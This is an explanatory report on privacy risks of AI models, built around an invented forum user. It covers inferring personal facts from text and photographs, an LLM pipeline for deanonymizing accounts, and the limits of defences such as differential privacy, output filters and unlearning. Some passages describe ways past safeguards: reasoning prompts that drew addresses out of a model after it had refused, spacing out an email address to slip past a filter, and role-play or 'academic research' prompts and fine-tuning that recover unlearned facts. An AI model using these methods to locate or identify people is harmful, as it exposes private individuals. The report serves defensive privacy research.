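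Gradient attacks require control of the training server or access to what it receives. In a hospital project, the server's operator would probably be a known institution with contracts and a reputation to protect, which makes an attack less likely than on an open network. But hospitals choose joint training because their records are too sensitive to share, so if the operator or an intruder did attack, patients would have much more to lose than most users of a search service.

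## Deducing personal facts that the model was never told

In attribute inference, an attacker already has a text or photograph and uses a model to deduce a personal fact that isn't stated in it. For example, if Hanne Torvik describes a hike in a forum post, a chatbot could work out from the route that she lives in Bergen. Because foundation models learn from broad data, the same model can also estimate her age, income or occupation.

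### Personal facts from online comments

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) published the first comprehensive measurements in *Beyond Memorization*. They read 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and recorded eight kinds of personal fact. They then asked nine language models to guess the same facts from the comments alone. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 answers Melbourne, where drivers often make that turn.

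GPT-4 did best. Its first guess matched the researchers' label 85.5 per cent of the time, and one of its top three guesses matched it 95.2 per cent of the time.

| Personal fact | GPT-4's first guess correct (2023) |
|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Current location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

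These figures measure agreement with human readers, who could not check their labels with the users. The researchers also counted only labels they were fairly sure of, and some of the facts were hardly hidden, such as a degree that the writer mentions having. In a breakdown covering five of the eight kinds of fact, GPT-4 got 69 per cent of the hardest facts right, but there were only 13 of them.

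Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, used a much simpler method. They trained basic classifiers on embeddings of Reddit comments and found statistically significant signals of legally protected characteristics. The embedding of Hanne's question to the medical search service might therefore reveal something about her even if nobody can turn it back into text. But a signal that is significant over thousands of comments can still give a poor guess about one person.

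A chatbot can also steer a conversation to draw out clues about the user. Staab and colleagues simulated this with GPT-4 playing both the chatbot and users instructed not to reveal their location, age or sex. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot guessed these facts correctly 59.2 per cent of the time.

### Where a photograph was taken

*Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent results on photographs. It tests an attack on 525 outdoor photographs from around the world, excluding famous landmarks. The attack asks a model to list visual clues, then to narrow the location from country to street using web search. It cost less than 20 cents per photograph.

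*Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares how well models and 268 people with little experience of the task can work out where a photograph was taken. The researchers took 500 photographs in California, including staged selfies and pictures of homes. They counted an answer as precise if it was within 564 metres, the radius that California's privacy law uses. *MMDT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests several risks of models that handle images, and its location test uses 1,816 Google street views without landmarks.

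| Test | Who or what guessed | Precise location | Approximate location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, 2026 | Gemini-3-Flash | 25.7% within 1 km | 58.5% within 25 km |
| Shi and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5-mini | 17.0% within 1 km | 48.4% within 25 km |
| Luo and colleagues, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.7% within 564 m | – |
| Luo and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-5 | 17.4% within 564 m | – |
| Luo and colleagues, 2025 | Non-expert people | 6.0% within 564 m | – |
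| Xu and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o | 27.1% correct postcode | 60.2% correct city |

How accurately a model can locate a photograph depends heavily on the kind of photograph. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues tested 25 models in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) and found them poor on generic street views but 61 per cent accurate on images resembling social media posts. In the Californian test, models did worse on private homes than on people in public places. Shi and colleagues found that vegetation and climate helped identify the rough region, while signs were the most common clue in photographs that the model placed within a kilometre. The banner behind Hanne would probably help an attacker more than the trees.

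A model that refuses to answer may still be able to work out the answer. GPT-4o gave Luo and colleagues a usable address for only 13 per cent of the photographs. When they told it to reason about the visual clues first, it gave an address for 74 per cent of the photographs it had left unanswered, although most of these addresses were imprecise.

*VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the location test to video. It gave 19 models 200 clips filmed from cars and scored their guesses of the state, city and postcode. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at around 60. Larger models tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.544, so size accounts for about 30 per cent of the variation in scores.

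### From an anonymous account to a name

Linking the nickname on Hanne's forum post to her real name would expose much more than her home town. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested how well language models can make such links. In their main experiment, the attacker starts from a LinkedIn profile and looks for the same person's account on Hacker News, a technology forum:

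1. A language model summarises what each account reveals about its owner.
2. The attacker computes embeddings of the summaries and keeps the 100 accounts closest to the LinkedIn profile.
3. A second model picks the best match or decides that there is none.
4. A third model checks the match and gives a confidence score, and the attacker discards matches with low scores.

The researchers used 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 forum accounts. At a threshold where 99 per cent of reported matches were correct, the attack found 45.1 per cent of the true matches. Embeddings alone found 4.4 per cent, and an older method that compares lists of attributes found 0.1 per cent.

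They also gave an agent with web search a summary of each of 338 forum users. It named 226 of them correctly and 25 incorrectly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person.

Everyone in these two tests had publicly linked their forum account to LinkedIn, and the researchers removed the links and names before testing. People who link their accounts are probably less careful than someone who uses a nickname to discuss an illness. A more realistic test used interviews with 33 scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. The agent named nine correctly and two wrongly, as far as the researchers could verify by hand.

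The attack also works better with more text. In a test on Reddit users who discuss films, it linked the two sets of posts for 3.1 per cent of users who had mentioned one film in both, and for 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned at least ten. An attacker would have little to work with in Hanne's single post, but far more in years of posts under the same nickname.

Lermen and colleagues also report that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, the attack would still find 9 per cent of true matches, and 90 per cent of its answers would be right. Their data can't support this, because it would require at most about one false match per million accounts without a true match, and they tested only 5,000 such accounts. Even if the attack made no false matches among those, the real rate could be hundreds of times higher than that, and most of its answers would then be wrong.

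### Is deduction a privacy leak?

The argument that Hanne suffers a privacy leak has three premises:

1. She did not disclose that she lives in Bergen.
2. The model makes this fact available to a stranger who would not otherwise have had it.
3. She would reasonably object.

If all three hold, somebody has learned something personal about her through the model, which is what privacy leakage means here.

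Each premise can fail. The first fails for a Reddit user who mentions their own degree. The second is doubtful if the stranger can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. In the test by Shi and colleagues, Gemini-3-Flash's median error was 9 kilometres but its average error was 521, so some answers were far off. The third depends on the setting, which fits contextual integrity. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (2026) contrasts a request to locate a private home with the same request for a public landmark, which few people would mind a model recognising.

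One objection is that Hanne published the clues herself. This has some force, because many Norwegians would recognise the hike and she could have expected them to. It has less force when the clues are scattered over years of posts and no reader would ever have put them together, because the posts did not then make the conclusion public.

Another objection is that a skilled person could deduce the same facts. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, says that the risk is not unique to language models, which only speed it up. Lermen and colleagues agree that their attack uses signals a good investigator would notice, but say the danger is that it costs less. Staab and colleagues spent 112 working hours labelling the Reddit users in their study, while GPT-4 took under half an hour and cost about $20.

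Suppose the epilepsy forum has 10,000 members. At $1 to $4 each, trying to name them all would cost $10,000 to $40,000. An investigator who needed three hours per member at $20 an hour would cost $600,000. Nobody would pay an investigator to identify Hanne in particular, but an insurer or a fraudster might pay for a list of people with epilepsy. The lower cost matters less if an attacker has already singled her out and is willing to spend a weekend on it. Longer lists also contain more mistakes. If 90 per cent of the names are right, a list of 1,000 people wrongly connects 100 of them with somebody else's illness.

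The stranger learns where Hanne lives even though the model only deduces it and no record leaves its parameters. Deleting her data from the training set would therefore not stop the deduction.

### The invented-person test

The model could deduce an answer about Hanne or recall it from memory. One way to tell which is to test it on an invented person with the same clues. For Hanne's post, a tester could change the nickname, email address and wording but keep the missed seven-mountain hike. If the model answers "Bergen" 80 times out of 100 for the real post and 78 times for the invented one, it is almost certainly deducing the answer. If it answers "Bergen" only 5 times for the invented post, it has probably memorized something about Hanne or her post, provided that the rewriting kept all the useful clues.

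Staab and colleagues came close to running this test when they created 525 examples with invented users. GPT-4 guessed the hidden fact correctly in 73.7 per cent of them, so it can deduce such facts without having memorised anything about the person. It scored 85.5 per cent on real users, but the two sets contained different texts, so the gap does not measure how much memorisation helped. The researchers also gave models the beginnings of 720 real comments to complete. The close matches were things like well-known jokes and web addresses, so word-for-word memorisation is an unlikely explanation for the accuracy on real users, although a model could still remember the gist of a comment.

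The evidence for photographs is less clear. Shi and colleagues took 479 of their 525 images from existing research datasets, which the models may have seen in training. To reduce this problem, Xu and colleagues used only street views from after 2023. A model might still know the street from older pictures, but that is not knowledge about a person.

MMDT and VMDT also test memory directly, by giving image and video generators captions from common training sets and comparing the results with the originals. Image generators scored between 0.63 and 0.78 on a similarity scale where 1 is identical, but they did not copy images pixel for pixel. Video generators scored around 0.24, though one sometimes reproduced watermarks. These tests lack a control with new captions, so they can't rule out that an image of "a treasurer at the spring race" resembles Hanne's photograph only because the generator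 followed the caption.

The invented-person test has two weaknesses. If the model can search the web, it may look up the answer, so the tester should turn search off. A clue may also point to one real person in the training data. If an invented post mentions being treasurer of Hanne's running club, the model might answer "Hanne Torvik" because it memorized the club's caption. It would give the same answer for the real and the invented writer, so the test would wrongly count memorization as deduction.

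### Naming someone from a photograph

If a model names Hanne from a new photograph of her at a race, it can't have worked out her name from general knowledge, as it might work out her location from the same picture. General knowledge can only link a face to traits such as a likely age. Xu and colleagues tested how well models guess such traits, using 435 selfies and identity photographs of 29 people. The models often guessed ages to within three or five years and did better on ethnicity, though GPT-4o often refused. Models should be able to make the same kind of guess about an invented face.

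The tester can replace either the face or the surroundings:

| Face | Surroundings | If the model still answers "Hanne Torvik" |
|---|---|---|
| Hanne's | Plain wall | It has probably memorised a link between her face and her name |
| Invented | Original race | It read her name in the picture, or remembers that she belongs to this club |
| Invented | Plain wall | The name is a guess, or the invented face looks too much like hers |

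If the model names her only when her face and the race appear together, it may be combining a weak memory of her face with clues from the scene. The tester should use several invented faces, since a single face could resemble hers by chance.

If search is turned off and no name is visible in the picture, a model that gives the correct name is very likely relying on memory. This case belongs with facts memorised across media, even if the model also reasoned about the banner. Removing the captioned photograph from the training data could help Hanne here, but it would not stop a model from recognising Bergen.

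### Harm from a chain of lawful steps

A leak can also come from several systems that each seem to work properly. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) defines "compositional privacy harm" by three conditions: each step is lawful by itself, the harm would not happen without every step, and the result has a real effect on the person and breaks the norms of the setting in which they shared the information.

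KC and colleagues give the example of a cancer survivor whose national law lets her withhold a past diagnosis from insurers. She tells a chatbot that she fears the cancer will return, and its memory feature stores this. Later, she asks the chatbot to help with an insurance questionnaire. It drafts answers that never mention cancer but refer to regular hospital visits and a career break for health reasons. She submits them, and the insurer's software rates her as a higher risk. The two companies never exchange data, and a review of either system alone might find nothing wrong. KC and colleagues contrast this with cumulative risk, such as the risk from two systems with weak security, where an inspector could find a fault in each.

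The paper is a legal argument without experiments, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Its first condition requires each step to be lawful, a weaker requirement than being harmless. KC and colleagues acknowledge that the chatbot's use of the old conversation might already breach the rule that a company should use data only for the purpose for which it was collected. Requiring every step to be necessary seems too strict. If the insurer could have inferred the illness from another answer, the chatbot's draft would no longer be necessary, but the survivor would be no better off.

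Linking Hanne's nickname to her name would often not meet this definition. Under European law, an inference that reveals a person's health can count as sensitive data, so a company that links her accounts without a legal basis breaks the law at that step. The definition fits better if each company has a legal basis for what it does and Hanne passes the information along herself without noticing what it reveals.

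## Defences and what each can guarantee

Each defence protects certain data at a certain stage. Deleting Hanne Torvik's forum post before training, for example, does not protect the question she later types into a medical search service. Differential privacy has a mathematical guarantee, but the evidence for most of the other defences comes from tests against particular attacks. A better attack can show that they protect less than those tests suggested.

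### Cleaning the training data

Removing duplicates reduces memorisation. Fang and colleagues call this an efficient defence, and it requires no change to the training method. But deduplication software usually compares whole documents or long passages. If a person signed 40 different posts with the same email address, the software would keep all 40, and the model would still train on the address 40 times. Deduplication also leaves one copy of every record in the data, which can be enough for a model to memorise an unusual string.

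Developers can also remove personal details from the data. A simple rule finds email addresses by their format, and a trained detector looks for names. Both work only on text, so for a scanned driving licence, one program has to read the text in the image and another has to recognise the licence number. If, for example, the first program reads 90 per cent of the numbers correctly and the second catches 80 per cent of those, 28 per cent of the numbers stay in the data.

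Faces contain no text, so finding them takes a separate detector, and the one used on CommonPool missed a great many. A developer with mixed data therefore has to build and check a detector for each medium.

Cleaning also removes things that nobody wanted to hide, such as a public helpline number or a product code that looks like a phone number. Even removing every name and address would leave the rest of Hanne's post, which a model could still memorise and a tester could still look for.

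### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much the result of training can depend on one record. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarding Data in Multimodal AI*, give the standard definition. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record, $M$ a training method that involves chance, and $S$ any set of models that could result:

$$P[M(D)\in S]\leq e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

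The privacy budget $\varepsilon$ sets the limit, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ makes it stricter. The other parameter, $\delta$, is a small allowance for outcomes that break the limit.

With a budget of 2, the factor is $e^2\approx7.4$. Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that a letter about Hanne was in her clinic's training data. Leaving $\delta$ aside, no attack on the model can raise those odds above 7.4 to 99, or about 7 per cent. An insurer who started at 50 per cent could reach at most 88 per cent.

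The same limit applies to extraction. If a model trained without Hanne's post had a one-in-a-billion chance of producing her email address, a model trained with it would have a chance of at most 7.4 in a billion, plus $\delta$. So $\delta$ has to be tiny too, because a value of one in 100,000 would raise the limit to about one in 100,000.

Developers usually achieve this with noisy training:

1. Pick a random batch of $B$ examples.
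2. Compute the gradient $g_i$ for each example separately.
3. Clip each gradient, which means shrinking any that is longer than a chosen length $c$ to that length.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise in proportion to $c$, and divide by $B$.
5. Update the parameters with the result, and keep count of how much of the privacy budget the training has used.

$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B}g_i\,\min\left(1,\frac{c}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2c^2I)\right)$$

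Here $\tilde g$ is the noisy gradient and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. If Hanne's unusual email address gives her post a gradient of length 8 and $c$ is 1, clipping shrinks the gradient to length 1. The noise then hides most of what is left. Clipping and noise also suppress rare but useful facts, which is one reason private training lowers a model's quality.

The survey by Zhou and colleagues includes a test with planted secrets. Noisy training cut their exposure from 31.0 bits to 2.8, and the model's error on new text rose by 8 per cent. Ordinary precautions against overfitting, including early stopping, left the exposure unchanged. In joint training, noise can also protect against the server that collects the gradients, but only if participants add the noise before sending their gradients.

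### What private training costs

Clipping is harder with CLIP because its loss compares every image in a batch with every caption, so no pair has its own gradient. Huang and colleagues therefore clipped the gradient of the whole batch. In the worst case, swapping one pair can reverse this clipped gradient, so the noise must be large enough to mask that reversal.

The researchers privately fine-tuned a pretrained CLIP model on four standard sets of small images. The table shows how often the model classified new images correctly.

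| Privacy budget | Largest factor for the odds | Handwritten digits | Clothing | Objects (CIFAR-10) | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | – | 99.0% | 92.1% | 95.1% | 93.8% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 98.7% | 91.4% | 95.5% | 92.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 98.4% | 90.4% | 94.7% | 90.3% |
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 97.7% | 88.8% | 93.2% | 87.2% |
| Before fine-tuning | – | 48.1% | 66.3% | 88.3% | 24.9% |

The losses are small even with a strict budget. But the model had already learned most of what it needed from images that the guarantee doesn't cover, and these tasks have only ten categories with thousands of examples each. Huang and colleagues, like the work they compared theirs with, also didn't count trying different training settings against the privacy budget. The experiment shows that a clinic could privately fine-tune CLIP for a simple task. It gives little evidence about training CLIP privately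 from the start, which is what would protect Hanne's race photograph.

In 2025, Google trained VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter language model, using differential privacy from the start. Its privacy budget is at most 2, its $\delta$ is about one in 9 billion, and the protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google gave the model 50-token openings from its training data and found no sign that it had memorised the continuations. Its quality was roughly comparable to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. That is a large sacrifice for a general-purpose chatbot, but VaultGemma shows that a useful guarantee is possible for web text.

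When Ustaomeroglu and colleagues fine-tuned models on student essays and medical cases, differential privacy removed most of the gains from fine-tuning. The contrast with the CLIP results makes sense because a model can learn what a handwritten 7 looks like from thousands of similar examples, while good predictions about a medical case may depend on details that few cases share.

### One person in many records

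The definition in Huang and colleagues' paper refers to datasets that differ in "one arbitrary person's data", but they prove the guarantee for one image-caption pair. The two are the same only if nobody appears in more than one pair.

If a person has $k$ records, the limit on the factor by which the odds can change grows from $e^{\varepsilon}$ to $e^{k\varepsilon}$, again leaving $\delta$ aside. With a budget of 2, Hanne's two records allow a factor of $e^4\approx55$. Five records would allow a factor of about 22,000, which guarantees almost no protection. These are upper bounds, and the actual leak may be much smaller, but Google says that VaultGemma can generally learn a fact if many of its training sequences contain it.

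A developer could instead clip the combined gradient of everything that belongs to one person. Hanne's clinic could do this because its letters carry patient numbers. The developer of a foundation model would first have to discover that Hanne, the treasurer in a running club's photograph, also posted on an epilepsy forum, where she used a nickname to prevent that connection. The developer would also have to find the records that other people created about her, such as a reply that quotes her post.

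Even a perfect guarantee for each person would not prevent every leak. As Zhou and colleagues point out, differential privacy doesn't hide the overall distribution of the data. A model could still learn what a typical Scandinavian runner looks like, or that Bergen is known for a hike over seven mountains.

### A penalty for memorised tokens

TRAP, the method that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues propose, tries to prevent memorisation at a lower cost. During training, it compares the model with a reference model trained on the other half of the data, and adds a penalty once a token's target reference advantage exceeds a threshold $a$:

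$$\text{loss}_t=-\log P_{\text{with}}(x_t)+w\,\max(0,\ \text{TRA}_t-a)$$

If the weight $w$ is 1, the model stops learning from a token as soon as its advantage passes the threshold. With a higher weight, training pushes the token's probability back down. The comparison with the reference model identifies the sensitive details, so nobody has to mark them.

If every token in a detail stays below the threshold, there is a limit to how much more likely the model can make the whole detail than the reference model does. For an eight-token phone number and a threshold of 0.5, that limit is a factor of $e^{8\times0.5}\approx55$. In the experiments, the method reduced memorisation almost to the level of a model not trained on the data, with little loss of usefulness.

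The method takes up to a third more computation, and the final model trains on only half of the records. It also offers no guarantee, because training doesn't force every token to stay below the threshold. If Hanne's phone number is in letters in both halves, both models learn it, so they don't differ on it and the penalty never applies. The clinic would also have to keep the reference model secret, because that model trains on its half without any penalty.

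### Inversion defences built for classifiers

Researchers have designed several defences for models like the door classifier at Hanne's workplace:

- **Limiting dependence on the input.** MID penalises a classifier if its output carries too much information about the image. BiDO makes the internal features depend less on the image and more on the label.
- **Negative label smoothing.** Ordinary training aims for a probability of 1 for the right name. This method sets the target slightly above 1 and the others slightly below 0, which steers an attacker's search away from the private photographs.
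- **Freezing early layers.** The developer trains the classifier on public images, then freezes its early layers and fine-tunes only the later ones on private photographs. Experiments suggest that the early layers matter most to an attacker.
- **Low-rank features.** LoFt squeezes the features through a narrow layer just before the classifier chooses a name, so fewer details get through.

*Rank Matters* (Yu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduced LoFt and compared these defences on classifiers for 530 celebrities. The table shows the results against IF, a strong white-box attack. In the last column, the classifiers were first trained on a large public set of faces.

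| Defence | Classifier's accuracy, small images | Attack success, small images | Attack success, large images with face pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2% | 82.2% | 99.2% |
| MID | 97.0% | 78.8% | 99.8% |
| BiDO | 95.2% | 51.0% | 98.4% |
| Negative label smoothing | 97.3% | 81.8% | 99.0% |
| Freezing early layers | 95.4% | 42.0% | 100.0% |
| LoFt | 97.1% | 13.0% | 64.8% |

On the pre-trained classifiers, every defence except LoFt was nearly useless. Negative label smoothing has done better elsewhere, though. Zhou and colleagues report a test in which it cut another attack's success by 80 per cent and lowered accuracy by about 3.4 per cent. In Yu and colleagues' tests on large images without pre-training, it cut the success of IF from 85.8 to 29.6 per cent. It stopped helping once the classifier had become good at faces in general, which suggests that it may not protect foundation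 models well.

LoFt's protection depends on how narrow its layer is. The 13.0 per cent attack success rate in the table is for 30 features. With 100 features the attack succeeded 48.2 per cent of the time, and with 512 the rate was back at 77.8 per cent. With only 10 features the attack almost always failed, but the classifier's accuracy fell to 76.2 per cent.

Yu and colleagues support the design with a theorem about a single linear layer. If the layer receives $m$ independent random values of equal variance and multiplies them by a matrix $W$, the best possible attacker who sees the output is left with an expected error of

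$$\text{error}=m-\text{rank}(W)$$

The rank is the number of independent combinations of the values that an attacker can learn from the output. With 512 values and a rank of 30, the attacker learns 30 combinations and has to guess the other 482. But the experiments are better evidence than the theorem, because the theorem is about recovering an input from its output, while the attack in the table works back from a name to training photographs.

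Part of LoFt's success comes from tanh, a function it applies after the narrow layer. Tanh flattens large values and makes the attacker's gradients very small. On large images, the narrow layer alone reduced the attack's success only to about 82 per cent, and tanh accounted for the rest of the drop. Tanh never maps two different values to the same result, so in principle it removes no information. An attacker with the parameters could target the values before tanh and might undo much of tanh's protection.

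All these success rates come from a second classifier, the kind of judge that Ho and colleagues found unreliable. The ranking of the defences could change with a better judge.

### Why they do not carry over directly

A door classifier can tell 530 people apart with 30 features because it has one narrow task. A vision-language model has to answer unforeseen questions about faces, signs and X-rays, so its developer can't know which details are safe to discard. Reducing its hidden states to 30 values would probably ruin it as a language model.

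The other methods have similar problems. MID penalises an output that depends strongly on the image, but a good description of a photograph should depend on it. BiDO needs a label that sums up what the model should keep. Negative label smoothing assumes one right answer, whereas a sentence can usually continue in several reasonable ways. Developers could adapt these ideas to a model fine-tuned only to name people, which is close to a classifier, but that would not defend the base model.

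Freezing layers seems to carry over best, because many developers already keep the vision encoder frozen. But the attack by Nguyen and colleagues can also draw on the projector and the language model, so freezing the encoder moves the leak to those parts, though it may make the leak smaller. Their main experiments compare attack methods, so they don't measure any reduction. Measuring it would require fine-tuning two copies of the same model on the same photographs, one with the encoder frozen and one without, and attacking both.

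Other results suggest that freezing is weak protection by itself. Oz and colleagues reconstructed training images from small classifiers built on a completely frozen foundation model. In the table above, freezing early layers gave no protection on classifiers that had already learned about faces from public data, and a foundation model's vision encoder has usually been trained on many faces too. Freezing does guarantee that the frozen part stores nothing new, so a clinic that fine-tunes this way knows which parameters it must not publish.

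### Output filters

A filter checks a model's answer before the user sees it. It might block anything formatted like a phone number, or compare the answer with a list of texts that the model must not repeat. Filtering takes little compute, needs no retraining, and can stop the most obvious kind of extraction.

A filter for exact matches is easy to get around. An attacker could ask for Hanne's email address with a space between the letters, or spelled out in a spelling alphabet. The filter's list is also a collection of sensitive text that someone could steal. It can help with membership inference too, because a service that blocks Hanne's real address but lets invented ones through confirms that hers is on the list. A filter protects nothing once the developer publishes the model's parameters, since anyone can then run the model without it.

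Services that return scores can make them less precise. Zhou and colleagues describe a method that smooths a face classifier's scores before release. It raised the error of the reconstructed faces from 0.0114 to 0.0448 and reduced accuracy by less than 0.4 per cent. A related method adds noise designed to mislead the attacker, but it was much less effective when the attacker accounted for the noise. For language models, a service can restrict the choice of tokens to the most probable ones, which reveals less about a hidden prompt. It can also instruct the model to keep the prompt secret, but this works only if the model follows the instruction.

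### Noise on embeddings

The medical search service could add random noise to the embedding of Hanne's question before storing it. With enough noise, this gives a formal guarantee, but the search would stop working. For a change of at most $\Delta$ between any two inputs, the usual formula for the noise is

$$\sigma=\frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

If every embedding has 768 values and a length of 1, two embeddings can be at most 2 apart. A privacy budget of 1 and a $\delta$ of one in 100,000 then require noise of about 9.7 on each value, roughly 270 times the typical value of about 0.036. Hiding a whole question this way is far harder than private training, where the noise only has to hide one record among many others.

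To keep their search working, services have to use much less noise than a meaningful privacy guarantee requires. Attackers can also train a network to remove the noise.

Another defence replaces only one value in the embedding, the first, with a code for the text's language. Zhou and colleagues report that with this defence, an attack's score for recovering the text's wording fell from 61.6 to 4.7 out of 100, while search quality stayed the same. It was much less effective for multilingual embedding models. The result probably shows that the attack was brittle, because 767 of the 768 values would remain unchanged. If the embeddings all have length 1, an attacker can also compute the original first value from the others, except for its sign.

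Eguard trains a second network to transform embeddings so that they keep what the search needs and lose the wording. In its own tests, attackers recovered only about 4 per cent of the content, and the embeddings kept more than 98 per cent of their usefulness. These results are promising, but they also come without a guarantee. A defence that preserves meaning well enough for a medical search will also tend to preserve the fact that Hanne asked about seizures.

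### Unlearning

If a model has already trained on Hanne's records, its developer can retrain it without them. This removes whatever the model learned from those records, but it requires a full training run. Unlearning methods are meant to achieve the same result by changing the finished model. Some lower the probability of the unwanted answers, some train the model to give plausible alternatives instead, and some disrupt the hidden states that lead to the answers.

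Researchers at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3 per cent of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (1 December 2026). The figure comes from their August paper, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026).

One study fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters on facts about 200 invented authors, then used four methods to make it forget two of those authors. A second model wrote prompts to recover the facts, for example by asking the first model to play a role or by claiming the question was for academic research. If a prompt failed, the second model rewrote it and tried again. A third model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed.

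| Unlearning method | Score on the standard test of forgetting (1 is best) | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.5% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |

The standard test compares an unlearned model with one that never trained on the two authors. SimNPO passed this test almost perfectly, yet the attack worked nearly as well as before unlearning. The headline figure is for RMU, which also did worst on the standard test.

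However, these numbers don't mean that the models still contained three quarters or more of the facts. An answer counted as a success if it scored above 0.2, so a partly correct answer could be enough. A person checked ten answers and disagreed with the automatic verdict on three. In two of those, the automatic check had counted a plausible but wrong answer as a leak.

Correct guesses can also be mistaken for leaked facts. In the paper's main example, a model correctly says that an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone could guess from his name. Gupta and colleagues compare their results with the model before unlearning, but a comparison with a model that never trained on the two authors is more important. If the same prompts "recovered" 60 per cent of the facts from that model, most of the apparent leak would be guesswork.

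They also asked the original questions in seven other languages, and only 2.95 per cent of the answers counted as leaks. The rate may be this low because they measured leakage by how many words an answer shared with the reference answer. A correct answer in Arabic would share hardly any words with an English reference, and the rates for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese were all zero.

Stronger evidence that unlearning can hide knowledge comes from a November 2026 Anthropic study, described in the Chinese news report *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (新智元, 2026). The researchers tested 23 models that were supposed to have forgotten hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Some did little better than chance when they had to pick A, B, C or D. But when the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the full answers, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right answer first for most of the questions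 they had answered correctly before unlearning.

In a few models, resetting several dozen of about 460,000 neurons brought some of the right answers back to the top. This result is harder to explain by guessing, because the test used only questions whose answers the models had known and involved looking inside the models for the cause. However, the test covered general knowledge that appears in many documents, and a single email address might be easier to remove.

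Attackers who can fine-tune the model have a further advantage. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) found that retraining brings back unlearned material much more strongly than clever prompts do, which fits the finding that fine-tuning restored passages from books. A developer who publishes the parameters after unlearning should therefore assume that someone will try to recover the material this way.

Unlearning can also damage the rest of the model. 王 (2026), in *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？*, reports on a team at Hefei University of Technology that tested vision-language models on 1,000 invented people. After unlearning with one existing method, a model repeated a single word when asked where a person lived, and gave the same word when asked for the hair colour of someone in a picture. Such a model would get an excellent score on a test that measured only forgetting.

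The team's own method fine-tunes one copy of the model to say "I don't know" about the people it should forget and another on facts it should keep. It then discards the changes from the first copy that conflict most with the second. The resulting model refused fluently and kept most of its ability to interpret images. The team acknowledges that a refusal doesn't prove the knowledge is gone. Its tests with leading questions showed only that the details were harder to recover.

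For Hanne, unlearning is most useful for stopping a chatbot from casually repeating her details while its developer prepares a new model without them. Her deletion request also has to cover every place where a fact is stored, because unlearning it in one medium can leave it available in another, and an assistant's saved photographs can reveal a fact she asked it to delete.

### Which defence covers which leak

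Most of these defences work on training data or on the trained model, so they leave users' inputs and deductions almost untouched.

| Defence | Extraction | Membership inference | Model inversion | Recovery of users' inputs | Attribute inference | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates | Reduces it for repeated text | Reduces it for repeated records | Probably reduces it | No effect | No effect | Processing the data |
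| Removing personal details | Prevents it for details the detectors find | Little effect | Helps if it removes faces | No effect | Little effect, since other clues remain | Missed details and wrong deletions |
| Differential privacy in training | Guaranteed limit per record | Guaranteed limit per record | Guaranteed limit per record, but typical faces remain | Helps only if participants add noise to gradients before sending them | No effect on general knowledge | Lower quality and more computation |
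| Penalty for memorised tokens (TRAP) | Strong reduction in tests | Strong reduction in tests | Untested | No effect | No effect | Half the records and up to a third more computation |
| Inversion defences for classifiers | Not designed for it | Not designed for it | Reduce it on some classifiers | Not designed for it | No effect | Retraining and some accuracy |
| Output filters | Block obvious matches | Can make it easier | Weaken attacks that use scores | Can hide some clues to a prompt | Can refuse, but rewording may get around it | Wrongly blocked answers |
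| Noise or other changes to embeddings | No effect | No effect | No effect on training data | Reduce it, usually without a guarantee | Little effect | Worse search or an extra network |
| Unlearning | Hides the text, but attackers can often recover some of it | Uncertain | Uncertain | No effect | No effect | Possible damage to other abilities |
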